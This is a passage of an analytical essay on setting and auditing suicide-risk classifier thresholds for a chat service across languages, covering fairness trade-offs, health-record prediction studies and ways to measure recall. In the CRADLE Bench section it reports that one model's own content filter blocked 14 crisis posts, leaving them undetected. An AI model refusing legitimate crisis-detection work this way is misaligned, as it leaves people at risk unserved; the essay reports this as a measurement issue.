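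A company should limit the alert rate as well as set a recall target, or it could meet the target by flagging almost everyone. Suppose the limit is 3% of conversations. The language with a shifted scale reaches 77% recall with an alert rate of about 1.2%, but the one with poor separation reaches only about 55% recall at the limit. If a language can't meet both requirements, the company should treat this as evidence that it needs a better classifier for that language, rather than hide the problem by quietly relaxing either requirement.

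For languages with no labelled cases, a company can still correct much of a shift in the scores by choosing the threshold that gives the same alert rate as in English, because ordinary conversations make up nearly all the traffic in both languages. This assumes that people use the service for similar things. If English speakers mostly ask for help with code and Hausa speakers mostly ask for personal advice, matching the alert rates would set the Hausa threshold too high.

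Matching alert rates across languages does not make a classifier better at separating crisis messages from others, and in some languages the classifier may not work at all. When Vangala and Navya applied their shared threshold to tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, which their model had not been trained on, the model labelled some of them automatically. Only 34% of those labels in Oromo and 38% in Tigrinya were correct, about the rate expected from guessing among three categories. With thresholds fitted to each language, at least 95% of the tweets went to a person instead.

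A sensible fallback for untested languages is to use only mild responses, such as a banner or a permanent helpline link, and to score an English translation alongside the original. Emergency calls and notices to relatives should wait until local evidence supports them.

Thresholds also go out of date. Lipton and colleagues propose testing whether the distribution of the classifier's outputs has changed, which a company could do every week in each language. Comparing longer periods reduces random noise but takes longer to reveal a change. With millions of conversations, even trivial changes will be statistically significant, so the company should decide in advance how large a change deserves attention.

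Recall can fall while the score distribution stays stable, just as poor separation hardly affects the alert rate. If teenagers adopt a new way of talking about despair, the classifier may miss those conversations while the charts look normal. Trained readers therefore need to label fresh conversations regularly, and again whenever the classifier changes.

Old test collections are a poor substitute for those fresh labels. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one official part of a tweet collection and tested them on another, the thresholds kept the correct label only 80% of the time for Moroccan Arabic, short of the 90% target. The shortfall disappeared when they mixed the two parts and divided them at random.

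### Asking before acting

A chatbot can get more information immediately by asking the user, whereas a better classifier may take months to build. Asking is well suited to idioms that could mean anything from tiredness to suicidal thinking. In a two-stage system, a sensitive classifier picks out possible cases and a more careful step is used to decide what to do about them. The heart-mind question was used similarly in Nepal, to decide who needed the full questionnaire.

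In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested such a system for Sword Health, where most of them work. A small classifier tuned for high recall reads each message in context. A larger language model then reviews the flagged messages and dismisses false alarms, such as exaggeration and memories of past crises. If it confirms a risk, the chatbot receives instructions on how to respond, including asking for clarification before escalating when the signs are ambiguous.

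| Test set | False-positive rate, classifier alone | With review | Recall, classifier alone | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 10.0% | 1.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| Reddit mental health posts | 7.5% | 5.9% | 89.0% | 88.1% |

The review removed most false alarms among the general prompts and lowered recall by about one point. It helped much less with the Reddit posts, where people who are not currently at risk may still write about serious distress. In a separate test on simulated conversations, the system detected 92% of the conversations that psychologists considered risky, but only 57% of the individual messages they had marked as warning signs.

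The simulated users and the psychologists were American, so these results don't show how the review would treat idioms from elsewhere. The reviewing model rules out metaphors, so it could dismiss a Bambara speaker's "crying heart". A second-stage review can't find anyone the first stage missed, and in an unfamiliar language it could easily discard people the first stage was right to flag.

Asking the user directly avoids some of this guesswork. Suppose an idiom raises the probability of risk from 0.05% to 0.5%, and the chatbot gently asks whether the user has been having thoughts of suicide. If 60% of people at risk say yes and 1% of others do, a yes raises the probability to 23%. In the earlier example, that is enough for human review or a notice to a trusted contact, but not for an emergency call. A no lowers the probability to 0.2%, but 40% of people at risk would say no, so the chatbot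 should keep showing the banner.

The same answers would help greatly in the invented language with poor separation. Lowering the first threshold to 1.27 and acting strongly only after a yes would reach 46% of the people at risk, with about 1,000 false alarms per million conversations. The score alone would reach 14% with the same number of false alarms. But the chatbot would have to ask the question in one in ten conversations, which many people would find intrusive. A company would probably have to ask less often and accept a smaller gain.

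These numbers hold only if people answer honestly. If only 20% of those at risk say yes, a yes raises the probability of risk to just 9%. Fear of the police or an overly blunt question could easily make people that guarded. Areias and colleagues report results only for their whole system, so the effect of the clarifying question alone is still unknown.

The app should show the banner before the user answers the clarifying question, because someone in crisis may close the app without replying. It should ask that question when a remark is ambiguous, before any more intrusive response. If the user explicitly states intent, the app should respond without asking first.

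### Language, country, dialect or way of speaking

A company could calibrate by language, by country or by something finer, and the right choice depends on which part of the decision it is adjusting. The cost rule can be written with the parts separated:

*as* + *c* + ln(π ÷ (1 − π)) ≥ ln(C_FP ÷ C_FN)

The first two terms convert the score into evidence. They depend on how people write, so they should vary by language and dialect. The base rate π depends on who uses the service. The two harms depend mostly on where the user is, because location determines which helplines are available and which laws apply.

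Keeping these parts separate helps with cases such as a Syrian refugee in Berlin who writes in Levantine Arabic. A threshold set for Germany would not suit the dialect, and one set for Syria would be based on the wrong helplines and laws. The company can instead combine evidence calibrated on Levantine Arabic with the consequences of errors in Germany. Neither country's base rate is likely to fit refugees well, so it is better to estimate theirs as a range than as a single figure.

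A dialect should have its own calibration when its scores behave differently and there are enough labelled cases to measure the difference. A single setting for "Arabic" could suit neither Morocco, where scores might be shifted, nor Lebanon, where they might separate risk from non-risk messages poorly. But splitting 100 labelled risk cases evenly among ten dialects leaves ten in each, too few to verify an 80% recall target. Partial pooling is a reasonable compromise because it supplements a dialect's data with data from the wider language until the dialect has enough cases of its own.

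When people mix languages, a service that chooses a threshold after identifying the language might switch from the Hindi threshold to the English one because a user added two words. Vangala and Navya note that software is also worse at identifying languages with little data. The service can instead average the risk estimates from each language's calibration, weighted by the probability that the message is in that language. If the software gives a message a 60% chance of being Hindi and a 40% chance of being English, and the risk would be 0.8% under the Hindi calibration and 0.1% under the English one, the combined estimate is 0.52%, just enough for the banner. If many users mix the two languages, their messages should be a separate calibration group.

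The largest difference may be within a language, between people who mention suicide directly and people who hint at it. Suppose 80% of risk cases are direct, with a mean score of 3.5, and 20% are indirect, with a mean of 1.5. At a threshold of 2.27, overall recall is 76%, close to the English figure, but recall is 89% for direct cases and 22% for indirect ones.

A company can't give indirect risk cases a lower threshold without first knowing which messages are risk cases. It can instead group messages by features it can observe beforehand, such as whether they mention death or contain a known idiom, and calibrate the scores within each group. Most messages that don't mention death are about everyday topics such as recipes and homework, so lowering the threshold for all of them would flag many harmless messages. The group of messages containing a particular idiom is much smaller, so it is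 practical for the chatbot to ask those users what they mean.

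## Equal recall, equal precision or one rule for everyone

A company with well-calibrated scores in every language still has to decide which differences between groups it will accept. Under the cost rule, the system flagged 86% of the people at risk in the invented Country A and 58% in Country C, because risk was rarer in Country C. Researchers have argued about gaps like this, often over software that predicts crime, and have proposed several standards of fairness, but in most real situations a classifier can't meet all of them.

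### The rival standards

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend one rule for everyone, which is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. They accept that error rates will usually differ between groups under this rule. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) reaches a similar view from philosophy, arguing that fairness depends on appropriate thresholds and that a miscalibrated score has the same effect as an inappropriate threshold. For example, if Korean conversations score too low for their level of risk, the effect is the same as setting the threshold too high for them.

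Equal recall requires that a person at risk in Osaka have the same chance of seeing a banner as a person at risk in Lagos. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this standard equal opportunity. It is attractive because it is measured only among the people the service is trying to help.

Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right for every group. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) cites Dieterich and colleagues (2016) and Mayson (2018) for this standard. The standard matters most to the people who act on flags. If reviewers find that one language's flags are nearly always wrong, they may start to skim them.

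*Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that calibrated scores can have unequal precision at a shared threshold, although people often confuse calibration with equal precision. Suppose a service flags 1,000 conversations in each of two languages. In the first, 900 have a 1% risk and 100 have a 10% risk, so precision is 1.9%. In the second, 500 have each level of risk, so precision is 5.5%. Every score is accurate and the threshold is the same, but precision is higher in the second language because more of its flagged conversations have a 10% risk.

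A company could also let recall and precision differ between groups, as long as every group meets the minimum recall and stays within the alert limit described earlier.

### Why the measures can't all match

If a share π of conversations are risk cases, the system correctly flags a share π × recall. At a precision of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of conversations without risk, 1 − π, gives the false-positive rate (FPR):

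FPR = π ÷ (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × recall

Chouldechova used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to show that two groups with different base rates can't normally match on all three measures. The table fixes two of them and calculates the third.

| Same in both groups | Base rate 0.15% | Base rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 80%, false-positive rate 1% | Precision 10.7% | Precision 3.8% |
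| Recall 80%, precision 5% | False-positive rate 2.3% | False-positive rate 0.76% |
| False-positive rate 1%, precision 4% | Recall 28% | Recall 83% |

The strangest result is in the last row, where the group with three times the risk has a third of the recall. Better engineering can remove the conflict only by removing the errors. With no false alarms, precision is 100% and the false-positive rate is zero at any base rate, so recall can also be equal across groups.

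Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the tool had equal precision and equal recall for both groups, its false-positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for scores rather than flags. When two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores can't have equal averages across the groups for both true cases and non-cases. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that calibration is compatible with only one equal-error condition, such as equal rates of missed cases.

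### Suicide prediction at a common cut-off

The clearest evidence of what a shared cut-off can do comes from a 2021 study by Coley and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry*, though it concerns predicting suicide from health records, not detection from text. The study covered nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients in seven American health systems. Of those visits, 3,143 were followed within 90 days by the patient's death by suicide, and 768 patients died in this way.

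They trained two models on the visits of a random half of the patients and tested them on the other half. One was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Both models used diagnoses, prescriptions, past attempts, PHQ-9 answers and demographic details, including race and ethnicity. The ROC-AUC figures below come from Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

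| Patients | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | ROC-AUC, logistic regression | ROC-AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 1.18 | 85.5% | 83.1% |
| Asian | 2.99 | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| Black | 0.56 | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 2.18 | 59.9% | 64.2% |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 5.71 | 64.0% | 67.6% |

At a cut-off of the top 10% of risk scores, the logistic regression flagged 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, 28% among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, and 10% among Black patients. The random forest flagged 7% among Black patients. Recall was high for Hispanic and Asian patients, as it was for White patients. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that at a stricter cut-off, the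 top 5%, one of the models caught nearly half of suicides among White patients and about 7% among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

Coley blamed methods that maximise performance across the whole population, because accuracy for White patients, the largest group, can hide failures in other groups. The team also suggested that barriers to care leave some groups with less information in their records, that clinicians diagnose and treat these groups less often, and that officials record some of their suicides as accidents. Simon, one of the authors, told Psychiatric News that "we cannot say exactly which reason is responsible".

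The problem appears to differ between groups. Both models ranked visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly, so changing the cut-off would not have helped much. They ranked visits by Black patients reasonably well, but the recorded suicide rate was about a fifth of that for White patients. A shared cut-off tends to give lower recall where the outcome is rarer, as in Country C, so it probably explains part of the gap in recall.

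I wouldn't rely much on the exact percentages, because only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients preceded a suicide, and the test used about half of the patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 10% figure is 0% to 23%, and even the upper end is far below the figure for White patients.

### Later audits

Other models have done better. Kaiser Permanente in Washington audited the model it uses to predict suicide attempts and found no racial or ethnic disparities. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* reports similar error rates and calibration for Black and White patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids.

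An audit can look reassuring because of the measure it uses. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) describes a study by Papini and colleagues of 1.4 million visits in Northern California, in which ROC-AUC was about 85% and varied little between groups. But at 95% specificity, recall ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who had the highest attempt rate, to 48% for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The confidence intervals for these two recall figures just overlap.

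The population a model was developed in doesn't reliably predict where it will work. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two published models at a health service on White Mountain Apache land and expected both to do badly. A primary care model from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, had a ROC-AUC of 81% for attempts within 90 days, although only about 1% of the visits in its original validation sample were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The other model's ROC-AUC was 68%, hardly better than existing screening. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) applied the same network's primary care coefficients in a mostly White Massachusetts health system and found a ROC-AUC of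 only 67%.

### REACH VET and its revision

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a prediction model called REACH VET since 2017. Every month it scans health records and picks out the patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk. A coordinator then alerts each patient's clinicians, who contact the patient, offer help and work on a safety plan, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025).

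The VA's original model used 61 variables. An investigation by the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, published in The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), found that the model gave extra weight to being White and male, and to being a divorced or widowed man, but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to the VA. Matthew Miller, who runs the VA's suicide prevention work, replied that the agency had considered it but that it was not among the most powerful predictors.

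Even if Miller is right about that, the model could still serve women badly. Women make up roughly a tenth of the VA's patients, so a variable that matters mainly for them adds little to overall accuracy. But male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, and even a perfectly calibrated model would probably put mostly men in its top 0.1%. The list's sex ratio therefore can't show whether the model serves women badly. Recall among women would be better evidence, but the VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged.

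The VA switched to REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to VA researcher McCarthy's slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. The new version includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that this version has "equitable performance across demographic groups" but gives no figures by group. The phrase could mean equal recall, equal precision or equal ROC-AUC.

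Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, report figures under the old model for one subgroup, veterans in contact with the VA's programmes for people in jail, in court or leaving prison. They recalculated scores for five months of 2018 and counted suicide attempts and deaths in the following 30 days. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their counts.

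| | All VA patients | Veterans in the legal system |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate per 100,000 in a month | 36 | 362 |
| Recall | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Precision | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0.09% | 1.4% |

The same cut-off produced different results for the two groups on every measure. The group with ten times the base rate had nearly twice the recall and about 15 times the false-positive rate. That group is better off when a flag leads to a phone call from a clinician, but the same results would suggest it was worse off if a flag brought the police.

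### Making the best-served group worse off

A company can make recall equal across languages by missing more people. In the previous section's invented example, recall was 77% in English and 39% in the language with poor separation. If the system ignored about half of its English flags at random, recall would be 39% in both. In a million English conversations with 500 risk cases, it would miss about 190 more people, without detecting any more in the other language.

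Pleiss and colleagues prove that if scores must stay calibrated, a method that equalises one error rate across groups can do no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions.

Supporters of equal recall can fairly reply that they want the worse-served group to catch up, and that a company that has to publish the gap will work harder to close it. Retraining can sometimes help. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* refitted the model using only veterans in the legal system. The share of cases it missed fell by almost two percentage points and its precision rose by 0.7 points, so about five more of these veterans a month would get help they needed. This small gain came without extra false alarms, but the refitted model found no more of the deaths.

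A minimum recall gives a company the same reason to improve without rewarding it for getting worse, because lowering English recall does not bring another language up to the minimum. But somebody has to choose the number. A minimum of 50% would allow a system to miss up to half of crises, while 80% was not achievable for the language with poor separation.

Equal precision has a harsher side effect. Under the cost rule, precision for the banner was 4.3% in Country A and 3.2% in Country B. To bring Country B up to 4.3%, the company would have to raise the threshold there, which would lower recall from 77% to 72%. Some people at risk would lose help because risk is less common in their country.

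### When the measured base rate is wrong

Applying one rule to everyone may not be neutral, because the rule depends on measured base rates, and the errors in those rates can differ between groups. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 American deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded as suicides or as injuries of undetermined intent. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of being recorded as undetermined were 2.4 times as high for Black people's deaths as for White people's. Some of those deaths were accidents or homicides, so the study measures only potential misclassification, but a model trained on such records could underestimate Black patients' suicide risk.

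A chat service can make the same mistake with its own data instead of death records, as in the example of the invented language with poor separation. The groups whose distress the classifier misses are the most likely to look low-risk in the service's logs. Checking calibration against faulty labels won't reveal the error, because the scores will match the labels.

Corbett-Davies and Goel anticipate this objection. They warn that developers will build existing biases into the system unless they define and measure the target carefully. They also say that calibration gives little guarantee of fair decisions. A classifier that scored every Hausa conversation at the Hausa base rate would be perfectly calibrated but could flag no one.

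They would correct the measurement and keep the rule. I think that is right in principle, but it may take years, and in the meantime a minimum recall protects people against some of these errors. The protection is incomplete because recall also relies on labels, and readers who don't recognise an idiom will leave cases that use it out of the calculation.

### Nationality as an input

If a system uses a country's base rate, a user's location affects the decision before the user types anything. Critics can call this stereotyping, because the system judges one person by how other people behave. Supporters can answer that ignoring nationality still means using a base rate, an average applied to everyone that mostly reflects the largest group.

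Medical research on race as a model input supports both sides, though it is only an analogy. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared models with and without race and ethnicity. Including them left overall ROC-AUC at 75% and reduced the variation between groups, which favours inclusion. But part of that reduction came from a drop for Black patients, from 79%, the highest of any group, to 76%. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, the model underestimated risk for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients, and adding race and ethnicity fixed neither discrimination nor calibration. Coley and colleagues' models also included race and ethnicity as predictors but still performed poorly for some groups.

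A user's country can change some decisions and not others. Suppose a user writes something 5,000 times as common in risk cases as in other conversations. The probability of risk is 71% in a country where the base rate is 0.05% and 33% in one where it is 0.01%. Both are far above the 0.5% threshold for a banner, so users in both countries see one. Only the first is above the 50% threshold for an emergency call, so the same words would bring the police to a user's home in the first country but not in the second.

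When the response is a banner, nationality changes the outcome only in ambiguous cases. A mistake in either direction does less harm there than it would with a stronger response, and asking the user would be more informative than relying on nationality. If nationality could decide whether to make an emergency call, a company would need to trust its base rates far more than anyone currently can. Using language to interpret a message, or location to find a helpline, is much easier to defend because neither assumes anything about how suicidal people from the user's country are. I would leave nationality out of the risk estimate unless tests on new data showed that it improved calibration without lowering recall for any group.

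### A banner or a call to the police

The downside of equal recall depends on the action. The table shows what happens if the company lowers Country B's threshold until its recall matches Country A's. As before, one missed case counts as much as 200 false alarms for a banner, and as much as one false alarm for an emergency call.

| | Banner | Emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in Country B, before and after | 77% → 86% | 15% → 25% |
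| More people found, per million conversations | 48 | 51 |
| More false alarms, per million conversations | 17,000 | 95 |
| False alarms for each additional person found | About 350 | About 2 |

By the company's own ratios, both changes do more harm than good. For the banner, the net loss is equivalent to about 7,400 unnecessary banners per million conversations, or one extra click in every 135 conversations. Many people would gladly accept that to give a person in crisis the same chance of help in either country. For the emergency call, the net loss is equivalent to 44 needless police visits per million conversations, and I don't see how equal recall could justify that when the people who bear it were never at risk.

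For a banner, the best standard seems to be a high minimum recall in every group, with a generous limit on the number of alerts. It matters little if one country sees more needless banners than another. A service that calls the police also needs a minimum precision in every group. Recall would still be lower where police treat a suicide attempt as a crime, because the threshold there is higher, but the people at risk might well endorse that difference.

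## How to measure recall fairly across languages

A minimum recall in every language protects people only if the company measures recall the same way in each one. Two teams testing the same classifier could report 90% for English and 60% for Korean just because their readers disagreed about what counts as a risk case, or because only one team looked for missed cases.

### Who decides that a case is positive

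Recall is measured against reference labels, and experts can label the same message very differently. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 10,003 prompts that express distress indirectly, mostly based on posts from Singaporean forums. The collection tests chatbots' replies, not detection, but the practitioners who helped build it also labelled what each user seemed to be going through.

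Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases for the user's intent, the reason for writing and the best kind of reply. Tan and colleagues scored each pair's agreement by dividing the number of labels both people used by the number that either used. Two people who each choose three labels and share two of them would score 0.5. The average was 0.51 among the peer supporters and 0.55 among the clinicians.

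Those averages understate how well the practitioners agreed on suicidal intent, because they include labels for replies, on which the practitioners disagreed more. Tan and colleagues measured agreement on each label with AC1, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether a message showed suicidal intent was 0.90 in both groups, but the peer supporters' agreement on whether the reply should give advice was only 0.07. The clinicians' agreement on whether a message showed distress without a wish to die was also low, at 0.25. A service that wants to reach people early has to distinguish such distress from mild suicidal thinking.

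Other published figures on disagreement also concern replies, so they don't measure how often clinicians would disagree about whether a user is suicidal. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five measures and were unanimous on 74.7% of the ratings.

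Some disagreement between raters about AI replies comes from differences in values that more training would not remove. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies after a 90-minute training session (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*). Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. One psychiatrist cared most about avoiding harm, another about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third about cultural context. The third gave 92% of the replies the same low score on how clearly they conveyed the chatbot's limits, because few replies reminded users that they were talking to an AI.

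Majority voting could distort measured recall if readers disagree about which cases show risk. If only one of three readers recognises an idiom as a warning, the majority label is "no risk" and the case drops out of the recall calculation.

### What disagreement does to recall

Tan and colleagues built six automated labellers, each imitating one practitioner, and ran them on the whole collection. The strictest classed 7.1% of the prompts as suicidal and the broadest 11.3%, or 710 and 1,130 positive cases per 10,000 prompts.

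Suppose the broader group includes all 710 cases in the stricter group plus 420 others. A classifier that flags 90% of the 710 and half of the 420 has a recall of 90% by the strict standard and 75% by the broad one. Disagreement between readers can therefore distort a comparison of languages, much as different Columbia cut-offs do.

High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about positive cases, the only ones that count towards recall. In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 60 Reddit posts for several kinds of crisis. For past active suicidal thoughts, AC1 was 0.98, but Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was zero. Those values would result if one expert used the label once and the other never did, so that they agreed on 59 of the 60 posts but on none of the positive cases. A more useful measure is how often both experts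 label a post positive when at least one of them does.

Krishnan and colleagues found very high agreement between three psychiatrists who used the same written guide, with kappa between 0.94 and 0.96. But they checked agreement on only 20 posts, and one psychiatrist labeled the other 496. Their version of kappa also treats a difference of one severity level as a small error. That difference changes recall if it moves a post across the cutoff between positive and negative cases.

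Routine records contain errors too. In the Lebanese helpline study, Ma and colleagues found 171 calls that matched more than one service record, and the records conflicted about suicidal thoughts for 17 of them (10%). They dropped those calls, as well as calls where an unrecorded answer could have changed the label. Counting a missing answer as a "no" would have labeled some people at risk as negatives.

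A company can reduce these problems by having at least two native speakers label each possible risk case and reporting recall against each reader's labels as well as the agreed ones. Bilingual readers can label a shared set of cases in both languages to check that teams use the same standard. The readers should come from more than one part of the community, since the high-caste men in the Nepal focus groups would have removed the question about suicide.

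### Native, translated and synthetic test cases

Messages that people wrote in their own language are the best test of whether a classifier will find similar people, but they are also the hardest to compare across languages, because Korean and English users may differ in age, severity of distress and reasons for using the service.

Translating one set of cases into every language solves that problem, because the people and their level of risk are then the same in each language. But like the tweets translated from Spanish, a translated set lacks expressions that only Korean speakers use, so it doesn't measure recall on those expressions.

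Translations need human checks as well. After Raihan and colleagues translated one set of Thai posts about suicidal thoughts into English and back, a score based on matching words was about 1 out of 100, while a score based on meaning was 0.76 out of 1. The low word score may reflect how Thai is written more than the quality of the translation. The meaning score is more reassuring, but it measures the similarity of whole posts, so a translation could score well and still soften the one phrase that expressed a wish to die.

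Synthetic cases are easy to produce in any mix of severity. VEILED-SH is partly synthetic. It keeps some forum posts nearly as written and uses language models to rewrite others as search queries, answers to a screening form or opening messages to a counselling chatbot. The models were told to keep the level of risk the same.

Two of the researchers reviewed 270 rewrites and estimated that 10.1% had not preserved the severity of the original (interval 6.3% to 14.4%). An automated judge had put the failure rates of the three chosen rewriting models at only 2% to 4%, on different samples. The human estimate is uncertain because the two reviewers agreed only modestly (kappa 0.32), and a rewrite they both reviewed counted as a failure if either objected.

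The messages in VEILED-SH were labelled after they were rewritten, so a change in severity needn't make a label wrong. A test that keeps the original labels is more likely to have wrong ones. If a tenth of its risk cases have lost every sign of risk and a classifier correctly doesn't flag them, a true recall of 80% will appear as 72%. If rewriting weakens Korean messages more often than English ones, the test will also show a language gap that doesn't exist.

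### What clinician-labelled sets can and can't show

CRADLE Bench is one of the more careful public tests of crisis detection. Four mental health professionals labelled 600 Reddit posts for testing and 420 for development. The labels cover suicidal thoughts, self-harm and several kinds of abuse, and distinguish current crises from past ones. Three leading models of 2025 detected 91% to 96% of cases of current active suicidal thoughts and 84% to 95% of cases of current passive ones.

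These figures can't serve as an English benchmark for the Lebanese results, because the two studies group the Columbia levels differently. Ma and colleagues counted level 3, suicidal thoughts that include a method, as high risk. Byun and colleagues placed level 3 with passive thoughts, although they also told annotators in their guidelines to treat any mention of a method as active.

Byun and colleagues also told annotators to leave a label out unless the signs were clear. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but it turns some indirect expressions of risk into negatives. A classifier then isn't penalized for missing them, and flagging them counts as a false alarm. The same rule would mislabel more cases of risk in a language whose speakers are usually indirect.

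After three rounds of double labelling, one expert labelled each post. A senior psychologist later rechecked the 131 test posts on which the labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This probably corrected some mistakes, but it missed any that the expert and the models shared. Corrections found this way also tend to favour the models used to find them. Rechecking a random sample of the other 469 posts would have shown roughly how many shared mistakes remained.

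CRADLE Bench gives no results by language, and its published examples are in English. A company could adapt the benchmark's labelling guide for Korean or Hausa, but translating the posts would cause the problems described above.

### Finding the cases that the classifier missed

Staff at a chat service tend to review the conversations the classifier flags, which measures precision but not recall. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that 91.9% of the self-harm labels on the social network Bluesky were correct. To estimate recall, the researchers also had people read a random sample of all posts.

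Checking mostly positive results causes an error that medical researchers call verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes sensitivity (recall) look too high, because doctors find fewer of the cases the test missed. A company that reviewed only flagged conversations would calculate a recall of 100% in every language.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 people screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Doctors biopsy 75 of those and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find five. Among the people biopsied, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

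The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that among people with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those who had no biopsy as in those who had one. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how the correction uses this assumption to fill in the expected number of cases. There would be about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones, so sensitivity is only 57%.

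The correction works the same way for a chat service. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and readers find 400 true risk cases among them. They then read a random 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged conversations and find one more. That one case stands for about 100 missed cases, so estimated recall is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%.

The estimate is very uncertain because one case in 10,000 is compatible with anything from about three missed cases to about 550. The 95% interval for recall therefore runs from 42% to 99%. If the readers had found no missed cases, the estimate would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 67%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

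Labelling mistakes can matter even more. If readers wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a risk case, they would add about five false cases to the sample of 10,000, and estimated recall would fall from 80% to 40%. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss.

The sample also has to be random. If staff read unflagged conversations because users complained about them, those conversations will contain more risk than the rest, and the correction will make recall look too low. If a second model chooses the conversations, the sample will leave out people both models miss.

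A company should also count a message as unflagged when the classifier returns no answer, because the person who sent it gets no banner. In the CRADLE Bench tests, one model returned no answer for 14 of the 600 posts because its own content filter blocked them. Its recall across all the crisis labels was 88% without those posts and 86% when they counted as errors.

### Stratified sampling

Reading more randomly chosen conversations is expensive. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) studied this problem in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. The act doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could choose whichever measure makes it look best. Wei and colleagues argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall. The act concerns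 illegal or rule-breaking content, so it may not cover crisis banners, but a company measuring the recall of its banners faces the same cost.

Their remedy is stratified sampling, the method described earlier in which readers concentrate on high-scoring conversations and weight the results to match ordinary traffic.

Suppose 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 20,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, and the other 20 are among the remaining 975,000. Readers review 2,500 conversations from the first group and 7,500 from the second. Each case found in the first group counts as eight, and each one found in the second counts as 130. The typical error in the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 100 to 57, the same as if readers had reviewed about 30,000 conversations chosen at random.

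The recall estimate still depends heavily on what readers find in the low-scoring group. They would usually find about ten cases in the first group and none in the low-scoring one, which gives a recall of 83%. If they found one case in the low-scoring group, the estimate would drop to 66%. A company can't skip this group to save money, because it contains the people whose way of expressing distress the classifier doesn't recognise. It could form the groups with a different model, or with scores for an English translation, to move some of those people into the group that readers sample heavily.

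### How many risk cases a test needs

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out the usual formula for planning a test:

risk cases needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ margin²

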